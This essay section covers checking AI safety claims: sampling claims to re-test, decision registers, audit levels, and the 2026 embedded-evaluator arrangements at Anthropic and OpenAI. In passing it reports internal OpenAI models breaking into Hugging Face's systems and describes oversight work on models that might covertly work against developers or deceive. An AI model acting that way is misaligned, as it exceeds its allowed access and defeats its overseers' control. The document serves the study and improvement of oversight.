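The third step keeps the benefits of discussion, which Wright showed can make a group more reliable. The fourth lets people check whether discussion helps. Suppose the first evaluator was wrong in 50 cases. If the second evaluator disagreed in 30 of these cases before the exchange and in only 12 afterwards, discussion led the second evaluator to drop 18 correct objections. People would have to weigh that loss against the cases in which discussion corrected the second evaluator.

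The best evidence for this procedure comes from guessing games. Participants with strong private evidence did worse when they saw other people's guesses, but those with weak evidence could gain from them. Separate verdicts are therefore most useful when both evaluators can test the model well. In Huang and colleagues' medical team, the AI agents chose the right treatment until they learned how experienced the clinician was, which gives some support for hiding a source's standing. But they could see the clinician's recommendation in both versions, so the experiment did not test hiding the verdict.

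If reviewers receive a developer's whole report at once, they can't avoid seeing its conclusion. The developer could send them the data a week before the rest and ask for their estimates. Even then, reviewers who accept the developer's account of its training experiment will share any mistake in it.

### Choosing what to check again

Suppose a safety case contains 200 claims, of which four are wrong, and a reviewer has time to test 20. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance of missing all four errors is

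(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.654

The reviewer therefore finds at least one error only 35% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 105 checks, more than half of the safety case.

Even 105 checks give less protection than the 95% suggests, because the error they find may not be the one that matters. If only one of the four errors could lead to a disaster, a random sample of 105 includes it 52.5% of the time, and a sample of 20 only 10%. A reviewer who can identify the 15 claims that would change the decision should test all of those first. If the tests are reliable, the reviewer will find any error among those 15.

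Some checks should still be random, because a reviewer may misjudge which claims matter, and a developer that can predict which claims will be checked may take less care over the rest. The reviewer in this example could choose the other five checks at random. Reviewers can also use random checks to estimate how common errors are, though a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer tests 20 claims at random and finds nothing wrong, as many as 26 of the 200 could still be false, at 95% confidence.

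The choice of what to check should also depend on where the claims come from. If 12 claims rely on one training experiment, repeating that experiment tests all 12. When few outsiders can afford to repeat an experiment, as with OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, it may be better to read its logs closely instead.

The developer should not choose the sample. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. Random re-checking has a stronger record than most of these measures. It was part of the successful reform of pollution audits in Gujarat, though nobody has measured its separate effect.

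### Keeping a register of decisions

When a result fails, someone has to find every decision that relied on it. A register makes this possible by listing each result with its source, the decisions that depend on it, the person responsible for each decision, and the conditions under which the result expires. In the virus example, the entry on further training would list the developer's release, the official's permission and the hospital group's purchase. If the engineers discovered that they had run the experiment incorrectly, the three people responsible for those decisions would need to know.

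Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and argue that findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions fail. Findings could expire after any change that the AI Security Institute thinks should prompt new tests, such as a longer context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) or extra training for a specialised field. The register could also set a fixed expiry date, in case nobody notices a change.

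When a source withdraws a result, it should notify everyone listed under that result. The trials in which authors were emailed about retracted papers suggest that a notice alone will change little. The register could therefore require each recipient to keep, change or suspend the decision based on that result, and to give a reason. It could mark the decision as unresolved until they do. Nobody has tested such a rule on AI evaluations.

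OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. OpenAI adopted the process in September 2026 and published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The process does not cover mistaken evaluations, but a developer that can publish reports of model misbehaviour could also publish notices of mistaken evaluations.

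A full public register might reveal trade secrets or show attackers which safeguards have failed. A regulator could keep the details private and publish only whether each result is current, expired or withdrawn.

### Levels and conditions for outside audits

Several groups have proposed standards for how much information evaluators should see and how much they should report. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels and recommend the first as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at the second level would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company as well as its models.

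Levels and claim marks would work best together, because readers can't tell from a level alone which claims the auditors took on trust. A second-level audit could still contain an asserted claim that decides the outcome.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They modelled this body on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

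Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around developers' claims and try to verify or falsify each one. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, wrote in 2025 that outside assessments can confirm evaluations or claims and build confidence in them. An assessor who sets out only to confirm a claim may never run the test that could refute it. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

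The most detailed demands are the five conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Companies should host several evaluation groups and let them report their disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

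### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Embedded evaluation of frontier AI began in 2026 with two small projects. In the first, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that the second team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team also had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

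In September, the heads of both companies promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement first, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

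Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. By contrast, the terms of METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each report, even when the same two organisations are involved.

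In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It also plans a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

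Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

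The table compares these terms with the Forum's conditions and with the standard terms that OpenAI published in 2025.

| | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | A handful of models and selected tests and records | Models meant for release, with deeper access when a test needs it |
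| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | Offered to every assessor, whatever the result |
| Editorial control | Evaluator | METR | Transluce | Shared, since OpenAI reviews for accuracy as well as confidentiality |
| Right to publish | Full, after brief redactions to protect critical interests | No veto, but redactions in preset categories | Redactions of non-public information, and nothing about internal-only models | Only with OpenAI's written approval |

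In the Transluce agreement, OpenAI gave up the most troubling of its old terms, the right to refuse approval of an entire report. The assessors can also say when redactions have affected their conclusions. However, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were internal. The OpenAI board's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so someone other than the company's managers could act on them, but the public will have to defer to that committee.

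Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). An attestation is better than an anonymous remark because it makes OpenAI answerable for the statement. But an employee who knows about a fault that managers deny would be much like the Boeing representative whose warning never left the company. Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest to something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

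### Why the companies set limits, and what critics say

Both companies say that some of what evaluators see must stay secret. Anthropic says this information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as details of training and computing power are. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Evaluators learn much more this way, but the public relies on them more, so any error in METR's reasoning could spread to everyone who reads its reports.

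Constantin reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it would be a poor reason to delay a finding that a safety claim was false, because customers and officials might rely on the claim in the meantime. An assessor could immediately publish that such a finding exists and when it was made, and hold back the details.

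Critics mainly object that OpenAI's programme gives less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

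OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for testing key safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme, reached the same conclusion. But Ahmad's defence has some merit, because an assessor testing a specific claim may not need to read every message in the company. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Narrow access is a bigger problem for errors that nobody suspects, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors, which a casual remark from an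 employee might have revealed.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose terms that would address many of these criticisms. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and state whether redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and the developer would publish its plans for each recommendation. Unresolved concerns would go to the board and, eventually, to a government body. Regulators already use on-site inspection for banks, nuclear power and meat production, but the two projects of 2026 were too short and narrow to show how well it works for AI.

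### Evaluators' own ties

Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still have reasons to please it. Goodfire is the clearest example. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but the offer could also be a reason to worry about a future deal. Goodfire's work is aimed mainly at OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent audit.

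Existing rules deal mostly with money. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation concerned. The Forum would also exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. These rules do not cover friendships or the hope of a job at a company whose staff an evaluator works beside every day. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods between jobs, as do Charnock, Williams and colleagues, and OpenAI has included them in its protocols. In a field this small, long cooling-off periods could exclude many of the people best qualified to do the work.

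Developers can also influence who examines them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle company secrets, but a developer could use it to exclude its toughest critics. If evaluators published how many people a developer had rejected and the reasons it gave, readers could judge whether it had done so.

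The people who propose the standards have interests too, since their organisations would benefit from greater demand for audits. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the audit proposals by Brundage and colleagues, and the heads of several evaluation groups signed the Forum's letter. But they have also proposed rules that would restrict their own organisations, and anyone can assess their arguments without trusting their motives.

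### Cost, leaks and scarce evaluators

Embedded evaluation takes a lot of skilled labour. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years, on one set of claims. The developer's staff also have to answer questions and prepare access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to save time. Testing the most consequential claims first would probably save more time, since a developer doesn't need 105 checks if 20 well-chosen ones cover everything that could change the decision.

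Leaks are a serious concern because evaluators working inside a company may come across secrets unrelated to their task. Developers can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take out of the building. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that evaluators can examine the most sensitive systems more securely on site than from outside. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover wrongdoing that leads to lawsuits. Agreed procedures for redaction and legal disclosure can reduce that risk, but eliminating it would defeat much of the purpose of oversight.

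The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could distort judgements about two leading developers. Access alone won't fix this, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

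OpenAI has agreements with four outside organisations and expects assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise, so many claims will have only one outside checker, or none. This may be the best use of scarce assessors, but an official who hears that four organisations examined OpenAI's models could easily think that all four had checked every claim. A list showing the origin of each claim would correct this mistake.

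### Checkers who relax

Adding a second reviewer can make a pipeline worse if each reviewer takes less care because of the other. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly less than one careful reviewer. Each would have to catch about 37% for the pair to match that reviewer.

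A pipeline can discourage cascading deference by assigning each claim to a named person, who marks it as checked and says what result would have counted against it. It also helps to have reviewers commit to a verdict before seeing anyone else's, so that they cannot simply agree. When two people check the same claim, a manager could avoid telling them which other claims have a second reviewer.

Managers can also measure how careful reviewers are by planting errors, as researchers do with AI agents. If reviewers find only four of ten planted errors, they are probably missing many real ones too. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Someone must also keep a list of them and remove them all before publication, so that the exercise doesn't introduce new false claims.
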